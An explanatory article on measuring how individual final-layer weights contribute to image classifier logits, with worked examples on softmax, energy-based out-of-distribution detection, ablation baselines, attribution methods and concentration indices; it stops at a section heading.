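# Do a few classifier weights decide a deep network's predictions? Measuring each weight's contribution to a logit

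## How does a deep classifier arrive at its scores?

An image classifier takes in a picture and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as airplane, bird or truck. It predicts the class with the highest score. A deep classifier computes these scores with a neural network, a chain of computing steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using adjustable numbers called weights, and training sets the weights by repeatedly correcting them on labelled examples. For most of the weights in a large network, it is hard to tell how they affect a given prediction. The last layer is an exception because it only multiplies and adds, so we can calculate what each of its weights adds to each score. This makes it a natural place to look for the reason classifiers give confident answers to pictures that show none of their classes.

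### From pixels to logits

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. An airplane image from this collection has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Convolutional layers slide small grids of weights across the image, and each grid produces a map of numbers that are high where the image fits the grid's pattern. Between these layers, the network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step.

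Later layers work on the maps of earlier ones, and the maps get coarser. In the last block of the CIFAR DenseNets (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016, *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*), they measure only 8 by 8. Global average pooling then reduces each map to its average. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step to replace the large fully connected layers that used to end a network, partly because averaging has no weights that could overfit. Most later designs kept one fully connected layer after the pooling, as did the widely used ResNet (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*).

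The averages form the feature vector h(x), where x is the input image. Each number in it is a feature, and the channel that produces it is a unit. In a ResNet, the last ReLU comes right before the pooling, so every feature is zero or positive. A feature is exactly zero only if its map is zero at every position, so the ReLU alone does not make the feature vector sparse. The DenseNet layout in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) lists a normalisation step directly before the pooling, with no ReLU between them, so a network built exactly to that layout could have negative features.

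The last layer turns the features into scores:

f(x) = W^T h(x) + b

W is a table of weights with one row per unit and one column per class, and b holds one constant, the bias, for each class. For a single class k the formula reads

f_k(x) = W_1k h_1(x) + W_2k h_2(x) + … + W_Dk h_D(x) + b_k

where D is the number of features. The result f_k(x) is the logit of class k, its raw score. Each product in the sum is the contribution of one classifier weight, the amount by which the logit changes when one sets that weight to zero. With features that are never negative, the sign of the weight settles the sign of the product: a unit with a negative weight for "airplane" can only count against "airplane", and it does so more strongly the higher its feature.

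How many weights count as "a few" depends on the network. Besides CIFAR-10, researchers often use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and 50,000/10,000 training/test split as CIFAR-10, but 100 classes. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network and dataset | Features | Classes | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 342 | 10 | 3,420 |
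| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 342 | 100 | 34,200 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 5,120 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 2,048,000 |

The figure of 342 comes from *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) and can be checked by hand from the network's layout. The network starts with 24 maps. Each of the 16 layers in the first block adds 12 more, which makes 216, and a transition step halves them to 108. The second block adds 192 to make 300, a second transition step halves them to 150, and the third block adds 192 to make 342.

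Each logit uses one column of W, so it sums 342 products in the DenseNet and 2,048 in the ResNet-50. If twenty of the 342 made up most of the "airplane" score, that would be about 6% of the column. The score would still depend on far more than twenty weights, because every feature is computed from a great many weights in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues give about 0.8 million parameters for a CIFAR DenseNet of this size, and the 3,420 classifier weights are less than half a percent of them.

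### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Suppose three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. A class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable, so a modest addition to one logit can turn an uncertain prediction into a nearly certain one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same result.

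Softmax also has no option for "none of these", so the probabilities of the known classes add up to one whatever the picture shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits, and the top-scoring digit received a probability of 91% on average. Giving a high probability that nothing in the input justifies is called overconfidence.

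Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, traced part of this overconfidence to the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Along a straight line leading away from the training data, the logits eventually grow in proportion to the distance. In almost all cases the gaps between them grow too, which drives the top probability towards one. But pixel values are bounded, so no real photograph lies arbitrarily far from the training data, and the argument does not by itself explain overconfidence on ordinary pictures.

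### Telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones

Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the network learned, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a photograph of a house number is OOD. A photograph of an airplane in thick fog is still ID, because airplane is one of the CIFAR-10 classes, and classifying it correctly is a different problem. OOD detection tries to identify OOD inputs before anyone acts on the network's predictions. The usual method computes a single score S(x) from the network's output and classifies the input as ID if the score is above a threshold and OOD otherwise.

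The simplest score is the top softmax probability. Its weakness follows from the arithmetic above, since softmax discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level, the energy score:

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

In physics-style notation, the energy is the negative of this quantity, so a familiar input has low energy. The detection literature mostly flips the sign, so a high score means a familiar input. The energy score is 4.17 for the logits 4, 2 and 1, and 14.17 for 14, 12 and 11, although softmax gives both sets the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 network. The top probabilities for an ID image and an image of a house number were 1.0 and 0.99, too close for any threshold to separate usefully, while their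 energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

The energy score is close to the largest logit. It is never lower, and it is higher by at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes, about 2.3 for ten classes. Anything that raises one logit, including an unusually large contribution from a single weight, therefore also strengthens the evidence that the input is familiar.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score tracks how likely an input is under the training data, because training pushes up the logit of the correct class on training images. This argument is incomplete, because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and so does not fix the common level of the logits, which is the information the energy score adds to those probabilities. The main reason to use the score is that it often works.

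### Reading the two error measures

Comparing detectors requires a common threshold. The convention described in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) is to choose the threshold at which 95% of ID inputs pass. The share of OOD inputs that also pass is the FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, using Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken photographs, as the unfamiliar input. The top softmax probability had an FPR95 of 34.7%, while the paper's own method, ODIN, had one of 4.3%. Out of 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, then, 347 would be accepted as familiar using the softmax probability and 43 using ODIN. Both detectors also rejected 5% of the familiar pictures, because FPR95 is measured at the threshold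 that accepts 95% of them. If only 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures are unfamiliar, ODIN rejects about 96 of them along with 495 familiar ones, so about five in six rejections are wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires no fixed threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The two measures are still usually reported together, as in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

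FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently, since FPR95 measures one point of the trade-off between true and false positives and AUROC covers all of them. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax probability with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. On pictures of textures, however, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

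A classifier can be overconfident on noise and still distinguish it from real inputs, because detection depends on how the scores rank the inputs rather than on their absolute size. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment, the digit classifier gave noise an average top probability of 91%, yet the AUROC was 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher.

### The claim about a few weights

In *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu and Yang (March 2026) explain overconfidence by looking at the last layer. They write that in trained classifiers "only a few dominant parameters drive predictions". An out-of-distribution input that happens to activate some of these weights can then raise the logit of an unrelated class. To prevent this, they cap the weights' contributions during training, so that the network has to base its decisions on more of them.

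One part of the claim, that the contributions to a logit are concentrated in a few weights, can be tested by measurement, whatever one thinks of the rest. Xu and Yang support it mainly with plots of sorted contributions. But almost any set of unequal numbers looks like a peak with a long tail when sorted, so "few" needs a number that measures how concentrated the contributions are. It also matters whether that number describes one image or an average over thousands.

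The proposed causes of the pattern are surplus weights, penalties on weight size and activation functions such as ReLU. Each is plausible, but showing that one is responsible would require comparing networks that differ in that design choice and little else.

The consequence is the hardest part to establish, and the baseline complicates it because some of the error comes from the choice of score. Xu and Yang test ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks on two groups of unfamiliar images: near-OOD (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and far-OOD (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes). With the energy score, the average FPR95 is 61.3% on the near group and 41.7% on the far group. Using the plain softmax probability instead, with the same weights, lowers these to 48.2% and 31.7%.

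Sun and Li had described much the same pattern on familiar images, with a subset of units contributing most of the logit, but they attributed poor OOD detection to the many unimportant weights, which add noise to the sum on OOD inputs. Their method, DICE, keeps the weights with the largest average contributions and drops the rest when it computes the OOD score. The other group caps the largest contributions, which DICE relies on, yet both groups report a lower FPR95 than the energy score alone on their main CIFAR benchmarks. Better detection after intervening on the weights therefore does not, on its own, show that concentration caused the problem.

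## What does one weight contribute to a logit?

Setting a weight to zero and recording the change in a logit works for any weight in the network, not only for those of the last layer. Xu and Yang (2025), in *ITP*, turned this into a general definition, which they kept in their 2026 paper. The contribution of a weight θ to class k on an input x is

c_k(x; θ) = f_k(x) − f_k(x; θ = 0)

The second term is the logit of the same network on the same input, with θ set to zero and everything else left alone.

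Setting a classifier weight W_ik to zero removes the product W_ik h_i(x) from the sum for class k and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the weight contributes W_ik h_i(x) to that class's logit. It contributes zero to the logit of any other class, which uses a different column of W. The contributions of all the weights in column k add up to f_k(x) − b_k, the logit minus its bias.

The full contribution matrix for one image is W with each row multiplied by the matching feature, so computing it needs no extra runs of the network. Xu and Yang compute and cap this matrix for every training image, which increased the time for a pass through the CIFAR-10 training set from 7.82 to 8.19 seconds.

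Other ways to define a contribution give the same number in this layer. One is to multiply the weight by the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes with the weight. The gradient of f_k with respect to W_ik is h_i(x), so the product is again W_ik h_i(x). A gradient normally holds only for small changes, but here the logit is linear in the weight, so the rate stays the same even as the weight goes to zero.

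The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the members could join. If we start with a column of zeros and put its weights back one at a time, W_ik always adds W_ik h_i(x) to the logit, whichever weights are already in place, so its Shapley value is also W_ik h_i(x).

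*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) proves this three-way agreement for linear models. The proof is about removing inputs, but it carries over to weights because removing either one sets the product W_ik h_i(x) to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the agreement to several methods designed for deep networks. So there is little to dispute about the number itself, but difficulties arise when it is used to explain a prediction.

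### An example with five units

Suppose a classifier has five units, two classes (A and B) and no bias. For one image, the features are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Unit | Feature | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B | Effect on A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
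| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 7.2 | | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The network predicts A. The largest weight in the table, unit 5's weight of 3, contributes nothing because the unit is off. So the size of a weight is a poor guide to its role on a given image. The same problem came up early in work on pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* reports that deleting the smallest weights often deletes the wrong ones, since small weights can be necessary for low error.

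Unit 1's weight for A contributes 6 of the logit's 7.2 points, or 83%. By Xu and Yang's standard, this weight would be dominant, but whether the prediction depends on it varies with what one removes.

| Set to zero | Logit of A | Logit of B | Prediction | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 4.8 | A | 92% |
| Unit 1's weight for A | 1.2 | 4.8 | B | 3% |
| Unit 1 entirely | 1.2 | −0.8 | A | 88% |
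| Unit 2's weight for A | 5.2 | 4.8 | A | 60% |
| Unit 2 entirely | 5.2 | 5.8 | B | 35% |

Zeroing the single weight flips the prediction to B, but removing the whole unit leaves A well ahead. For unit 2, removing the whole unit flips the prediction to B, but zeroing the single weight does not.

### One weight or the whole unit

For a single logit, removing the weight has the same effect as removing the unit. Unit 1 affects A's logit only through its weight for A, so removing either one lowers that logit by 6 points. But removing the unit also lowers B's logit by 5.6 points.

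For questions about unfamiliar inputs, disturbing a unit is more realistic than disturbing a weight, even though the definition works weight by weight. An unusual image can change the features but not the weights, and a changed feature acts on all classes at once. Suppose an OOD image drives unit 1 to 8 and leaves the other features unchanged. A's logit rises to 13.2 and B's to 10.4, and the probability of A goes from 92% to 94%.

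### One logit or the margin

The last column of the first table gives each unit's effect on the margin between A and B, which is (W_iA − W_iB) h_i(x). Unit 1 provides 83% of A's logit but only 0.4 of the 2.4 points of margin, about 17%. Unit 2 adds 3 points, more than the whole margin, and unit 3 subtracts 1.2. Without unit 2's contribution, A's logit would be lower than B's.

OOD detection complicates this because the energy score depends on the level of the logits as well as their differences. Removing unit 1 barely changes the probabilities, but it lowers the energy score from 7.29 to 1.33, which is enough to decide whether the image is treated as in-distribution. The margin is therefore the right quantity to examine when explaining a prediction, but explaining an energy score requires the logits themselves.

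Contributions to a single logit can also mislead because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Subtracting 1.4 from both of unit 1's weights therefore leaves the probabilities the same on every image. But the weights become 0.1 and 0, and the contribution to A drops from 6 to 0.4, so it is no longer dominant. Two classifiers that always give identical probabilities can thus differ greatly in how concentrated their contributions are.

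Training removes most of this freedom. The usual loss changes a unit's weights by amounts that sum to zero across the classes, so it never changes their average. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then shrinks that average towards zero. Xu and Yang train with weight decay, as most people do. In a network trained this way, a contribution to class k roughly measures the unit's support for k relative to the average class. With only two classes, weights of 1.5 and 1.4 would end up near 0.05 and −0.05, so the example overstates the problem. With a hundred classes, however, "leopard" and "tiger" can both have large positive weights from the same unit, as long as its weights for other classes offset them. The unit then dominates both logits but does little to distinguish a leopard from a tiger.

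Studies of whole networks also have to choose a target, the output quantity to which they measure contributions. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how the hidden units of a ResNet-50 contribute to its output on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Measuring contributions to each of the 1,000 logits separately would have added a third dimension to their table of units by images, which they considered intractable. They used the top logit as the standard target, and their code also offers the sum of the highest few logits and the entropy of the output, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The top logit is a sensible choice for their purpose, but using it would rank unit 1 first in the example above.

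### What counts as absence

Setting a weight to zero has the same effect on the logit as its unit being off. But some units may almost never be off. Suppose unit 1 is close to 4 on every image. It then contributes about 6 to A whatever the image shows, so it acts like a bias. One could delete the weight, add 6 to A's bias and get nearly the same logits as before.

The alternative is to compare the feature with its average m_i over many images. The contribution is then W_ik (h_i(x) − m_i). The contributions in a column add up to the difference between this image's logit and the average logit. If the five averages are 4, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the contributions to A are 0, 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.6. They sum to 0.9, the difference between 7.2 and an average logit of 6.3. Unit 1 no longer contributes. Unit 5, which contributed nothing before, now has a negative contribution to A because it is usually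 slightly active but is inactive on this image.

Most of the debate about this choice comes from research on language models, where switching off a component to see what it does is called ablation. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that zero can be a highly unusual value and may then send a strong signal of its own, while the average is the best guess at an unknown value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, since a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well than with mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero in its main experiments, but calls it an arbitrary value for the model and repeats the experiments with averages as a check.

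Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, quantify the problem by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or produce activations that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Any other replacement that ignores the input deletes just as much information, so any extra damage it does must be spoofing.

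They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation in that model therefore came from the effect of a strange value on later layers.

This objection to zero does not apply to the logits, because a classifier's last layer has no later layers to disrupt. With zero as the baseline, the contributions account for the full size of the logit, which the energy score uses, while with the average they account for what sets this image apart from others. If we measure damage by the squared change in the logit, the average is the best constant in Li and Janson's sense.

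The choice of baseline matters a good deal when reading published plots. Xu and Yang support their claim with contribution matrices averaged over the ID test set. Averaging W_ik h_i(x) over images gives W_ik m_i, which is the part that the average baseline removes. Measured against the averages of those same images, every weight's mean contribution would be zero. A tall bar in such a plot can therefore come from a unit that recognises the class or from one that is active for nearly every image, and the plot doesn't show which. Their earlier method accounted for averages by comparing each contribution at test time with that weight's mean contribution over the training images of its class.

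### The same logit in other coordinates

Contributions also depend on the axes used to write the features. Suppose the feature vector and a class's weight vector are both (3, 4). The contributions are 9 and 16, and the logit is 25. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the feature vector, both vectors become (5, 0), and the contributions become 25 and 0. The logit is still 25 because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, but all of it now comes from one weight. A different rotation would split it into 12.5 and 12.5.

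One can do this to an entire classifier. The first axis points along the weights of class 1, the first two axes together span the weights of classes 1 and 2, and each further axis extends the span to include the next class. Class 1 then has a single non-zero weight, class 2 has at most two, and so on. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this leaves at most 55 of the 5,120 classifier weights non-zero, and every logit on every image is unchanged. This works for any classifier with fewer classes than features, including one with random weights. So the claim that a few weights produce the logit is meaningless unless one specifies the coordinates.

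The network's own units are the obvious choice of axes, and one reason to prefer them is that ReLU acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), which has length 3. If (3, −4) is first rotated to (5, 0), ReLU changes nothing and the result has length 5. Rotating a layer before its ReLU and rotating back afterwards therefore does not generally recover the original output. Global average pooling also keeps these axes, since it averages each map separately.

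Some changes to a ReLU network leave its output intact, such as reordering the units, or doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. For example, doubling unit 1's feature to 8 and halving its weight for A to 0.75 still gives a contribution of 6. These changes preserve the contributions but can alter the sizes of the weights, which is a good argument for studying contributions instead of raw weights.

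The argument from ReLU is weaker support for treating each unit as a separate piece of evidence. Everything after the last ReLU is linear, so the classifier can respond to a direction that combines many units as easily as to a single unit. If training has put the useful information into such directions, the contributions of individual units only show how each direction is spread over the units. In a DenseNet without a ReLU before the pooling, the argument does not apply to the final features. The units are still a reasonable default. Methods that drop or cap individual contributions depend on this choice of coordinates, because they would be different methods in rotated coordinates.

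### Why contributions stop adding up in earlier layers

The definition works for any weight in the network, but only in the last layer do the contributions sum to the logit. The smallest network with an earlier layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

f(x) = v · ReLU(u · x)

With x = 1, u = 2 and v = 3, the logit is 6. Setting u to zero makes the hidden unit's output 0, so the logit drops to 0. Setting v to zero also makes the logit 0. Each weight therefore has a contribution of 6, and the two contributions sum to 12, twice the logit. The whole logit is counted for each weight because the two weights lie on the same path and multiply each other. This double counting doesn't happen in the last layer, because two classifier weights never lie on the same path.

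Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved a general rule that explains the double count. The rule gives each weight a score, the weight times its gradient, which for these two weights equals the contribution. In a ReLU network, the scores of all weights entering a hidden unit, including its bias, add up to the same total as the scores of all weights leaving it. Without biases, every layer of a simple feedforward network therefore has the same total, which equals the logit when the gradient is that of the logit. Adding the scores across two layers gives twice the logit, and adding them across a plain chain of fifty layers would give fifty times the logit.

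Comparing scores between layers is misleading because each layer's scores have the same total, so the average score of a weight is lower in a larger layer, whatever the weights do. Tanaka and colleagues show that pruning by such scores removes weights from the largest layer first and can delete the whole layer, leaving the network untrainable. A list of the "most important" weights in a whole network would also favour small layers.

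ReLU causes a second problem, which is that the weights' contributions may not sum to the logit. Suppose a hidden unit receives two inputs of 1 through weights of 3 and −2, and its output feeds the logit through a weight of 1. The logit is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Without the weight of 3, the unit receives −2 and outputs 0, so the logit falls by 1. Without the weight of −2, the logit rises to 3. The two weights therefore contribute 1 and −2, which sum to −1, although the logit is 1.

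The methods that agreed in the last layer now disagree. The table gives their results for both small networks. Its last row is Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual values, then multiplies the average by the difference between the actual values and the baseline. In the table, the baseline is zero for all the weights shown.

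| Method | u and v (logit 6) | Sum | Weights 3 and −2 (logit 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting to zero | 6 and 6 | 12 | 1 and −2 | −1 |
| Weight times gradient | 6 and 6 | 12 | 3 and −2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 and −2 | 1 |

Only the last two methods always give contributions that add up to the logit, and they still disagree about the individual weights in the second network. None of the four methods is simply correct. Setting a weight to zero accurately measures the effect of removing that one weight, but it does not always divide the logit into parts.

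### Approximations from pruning

Cost is the other obstacle in earlier layers. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, point out that removing each of m weights in turn takes m + 1 runs over the dataset, with m usually in the millions. Pruning research has developed most of the shortcuts. They estimate how much the loss, the error that training minimises, would change if a weight disappeared. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and H for its second derivative, *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the estimate for a single weight as

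change in loss ≈ −θ g + ½ θ² H

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used only the second term. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. Without the second assumption, they would have needed a second derivative for every pair of weights, or about 6.5 million for a network with 2,600 adjustable parameters. Computing the second derivatives for single weights takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

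Their test network classified handwritten zip code digits. The predicted increase in error agreed well with the actual increase until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30%. After that the two diverged, partly because the neglected pair terms mattered more and more. In the tiny network with u = 2 and v = 3, the single-weight terms give a logit change of −6 − 6 = −12 when both weights are removed. The pair term adds 6, which gives the correct change of −6.

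The assumption of a zero gradient can also fail. *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that language models are usually pruned on data outside their training set, where the gradient is not zero. Even at a perfect minimum, only the average gradient over the training images is zero, and a single image can have a large gradient. An estimate that drops the first term is therefore unsuitable for studying individual predictions, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

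SNIP keeps the first term and drops the second. Lee and colleagues attach a switch to every weight, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and compute how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to move away from 1. One forward and one backward pass give this for all weights. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the score as the absolute value of weight times gradient. A weight that supports a class and one that opposes it can therefore get the same score. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) also loses the sign, because it defines importance as the squared change in error, and it treats the parameters as independent. According to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), first-order estimates like these are still widely used because second derivatives take too much computation for large networks.

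The bigger problem is that the loss is the wrong target for finding what drives a logit. A method based on the loss can underrate a weight that dominates a logit. In the five-unit example, with A as the correct class, deleting unit 1's weight for A lowers A's logit by exactly 6 and raises the loss by 3.54, from 0.09 to 3.63. The first-order estimate of that increase is 0.50, and adding the second-order term brings it to 1.87. Both estimates are far too low because the network is already confident. The loss is almost flat when the probability of the correct class is near one, and the estimates extrapolate from that flat region over a large step.

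### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Shapley values have the strongest theoretical backing because they are the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that the parts add up to the whole. Outside linear layers, calculating them exactly is infeasible, because even 342 weights, the number in one column of the CIFAR DenseNet, have about 10^103 subsets. One has to estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which the weights could be added, which introduces sampling error. Many of the subsets also leave out most of the weights, so the average includes networks that behave nothing like the trained one.

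Integrated Gradients takes less computation because it needs a handful of gradients along the path. Its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. However, they depend on the baseline and the straight path, and they do not measure the effect of removing one weight. In the network with weights 3 and −2, the method assigns the first weight a contribution of 3, although removing that weight lowers the logit by only 1.

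Even approximate methods can take hours. Xu and Yang compared the preparation time that three OOD detectors need on ImageNet. Two of them rank weights using extra gradient computations. The one based on Shapley values took 7.3 hours, and the one based on the sensitivity of the output took 8.8. Xu and Yang's own 2025 method uses the product W_ik h_i(x) and took 0.24 hours. Part of the gap is because the two slower methods could not process images in batches.

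Melander and colleagues used Integrated Gradients for the hidden layers of ResNet-50, with ten steps along the path. They also tried activation times gradient, which needs only one gradient, but describe it as prone to noise. Because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, they could sum the contributions at all positions of a map into one number per channel. They analyzed channels rather than weights, which avoids counting weights on the same path twice within a layer. Applied to the pooled features with zero as the baseline, their measure would again give W_ik h_i(x), with k as the top class.

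## How can concentration be put into a number?

Most evidence for concentration consists of plots of sorted average contributions. Sun and Li plot this curve for "airplane", and Xu and Yang show curves from three architectures and three datasets.

These curves are weak evidence of concentration, because even random numbers look concentrated once sorted. Among 512 draws from a normal distribution centered at zero, about half lie within 0.67 standard deviations of zero, while the largest is usually about 3 standard deviations above it. The sorted curve is nearly flat in the middle and rises steeply at the right, although all the draws came from the same distribution.

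Sun and Li also plot contributions on OOD images, keeping the units in their ID order. The ID curve has to rise smoothly because the units are sorted by their average ID contributions, while the OOD curve can go up and down. The OOD curve would also rise smoothly if the units were sorted by their average OOD contributions. The comparison helps find units that behave differently on OOD images, but it doesn't show which set of contributions is more concentrated.

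### How concentrated would random weights look?

The effective number is the square of the sum of the absolute contributions, divided by the sum of their squares. In the five-unit example, the contributions to A's logit are 6, 2, −1, 0.2 and 0. Their absolute values add up to 9.2 and their squares to 41.04, so the effective number is 9.2² / 41.04 = 2.06. The five contributions are about as concentrated as two equal ones would be.

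Whether a value is low depends on what chance alone would produce. A null model supplies that comparison by describing the numbers we would expect if there were nothing to find. Suppose that each weight in a column is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, and that each feature is the ReLU of another such draw. For a large number D of units, the effective number is then about

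D × (mean |W| × mean h)² / (mean W² × mean h²)

With a standard deviation of 1 for all the draws, mean |W| is 0.798, mean h is 0.399, mean W² is 1 and mean h² is 0.5. The result is 2D/π², or about 20% of the units, which is about 104 of 512 units in a ResNet-18, 69 of 342 in the CIFAR DenseNet and 415 of 2,048 in a ResNet-50. The top tenth of the units hold about 59% of the absolute total. In a plot of this random column, a small subset of units would appear to dominate the logit, although no training has taken place.

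The 20% is the product of two factors. Uneven weights alone would reduce the effective number to 64% of the units, and uneven features alone would reduce it to 32%. Multiplying two uneven quantities makes the result more uneven than either. Melander and colleagues report that contributions in ResNet-50 are sparser than activations at every layer they measured. Because of this multiplication, some of that difference would arise even if the network's later weights were random.

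The null model's result depends on what it assumes about the features. If each feature were the average of 16 independent ReLU outputs, as global average pooling would produce from a 4 by 4 map of unrelated values, the features would be much more even, and the effective number would rise to about 56% of the units, or 287 of 512. Neighbouring positions in a real map are correlated, so neither 104 nor 287 is the right chance level for a trained network.

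A safer comparison keeps the features of a real image fixed, shuffles the column's weights among the units, and recomputes the effective number many times. Shuffling changes which weight goes with which feature but preserves how uneven the weights and the features are. If the real effective number is clearly lower than the shuffled ones, large weights tend to belong to strongly active units. If it is about the same, the concentration comes from the unevenness of the weights and features themselves. Shuffling doesn't show whether training caused that unevenness, so it is also worth comparing with the untrained network.

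### Four indices on the same contributions

The simplest index is the share of the largest contribution in the absolute sum, which is 6 / 9.2 = 65% for A's logit. The Hoyer index rescales the quantities in the effective number to run from 0, when all N contributions are equal in size, to 1, when only one is non-zero:

Hoyer = (√N − Σ|c| / √(Σc²)) / (√N − 1)

For A's logit this is (2.24 − 1.44) / (2.24 − 1) = 0.65.

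The Gini index comes from research on inequality of wealth. It can be read off a sorted curve after adding up the values from the smallest to the largest. If all contributions were equal, this running total would be a straight diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between the diagonal and the actual curve. With |c|₍ₖ₎ as the k-th smallest absolute contribution, the formula is

Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|c|₍ₖ₎ / Σ|c|) × (N − k + ½) / N

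The sorted values 0, 0.2, 1, 2 and 6 get the multipliers 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The products add up to 9.2, which happens to be the sum of the values too. Dividing the products' total by the sum of the values and by 5, the number of values, gives 0.2, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.60.

The same calculations work for the contributions to the margin between A and B, which are 0.4, 3, −1.2, 0.2 and 0. The last column gives approximate values for the first null model.

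| Index | Possible values | A's logit | A minus B | Random column of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 1/N to 1 | 65% | 63% | 3% |
| Effective number | 1 to N | 2.06 | 2.17 | 104 |
| Hoyer index | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gini index | 0 to 1 − 1/N | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

The logit and the margin are about equally concentrated by every index, yet unit 1 dominates the logit and unit 2 dominates the margin. No index identifies the dominant unit, so similar values don't imply that the same weights contribute most.

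The indices also rank the two columns' concentration differently. The random column has a higher Gini index than the five-unit example but a lower Hoyer index. Its Gini index is as high as 0.79 partly because half of the random features are zero, which alone accounts for 0.5.

### How the indices treat size, zeros and sign

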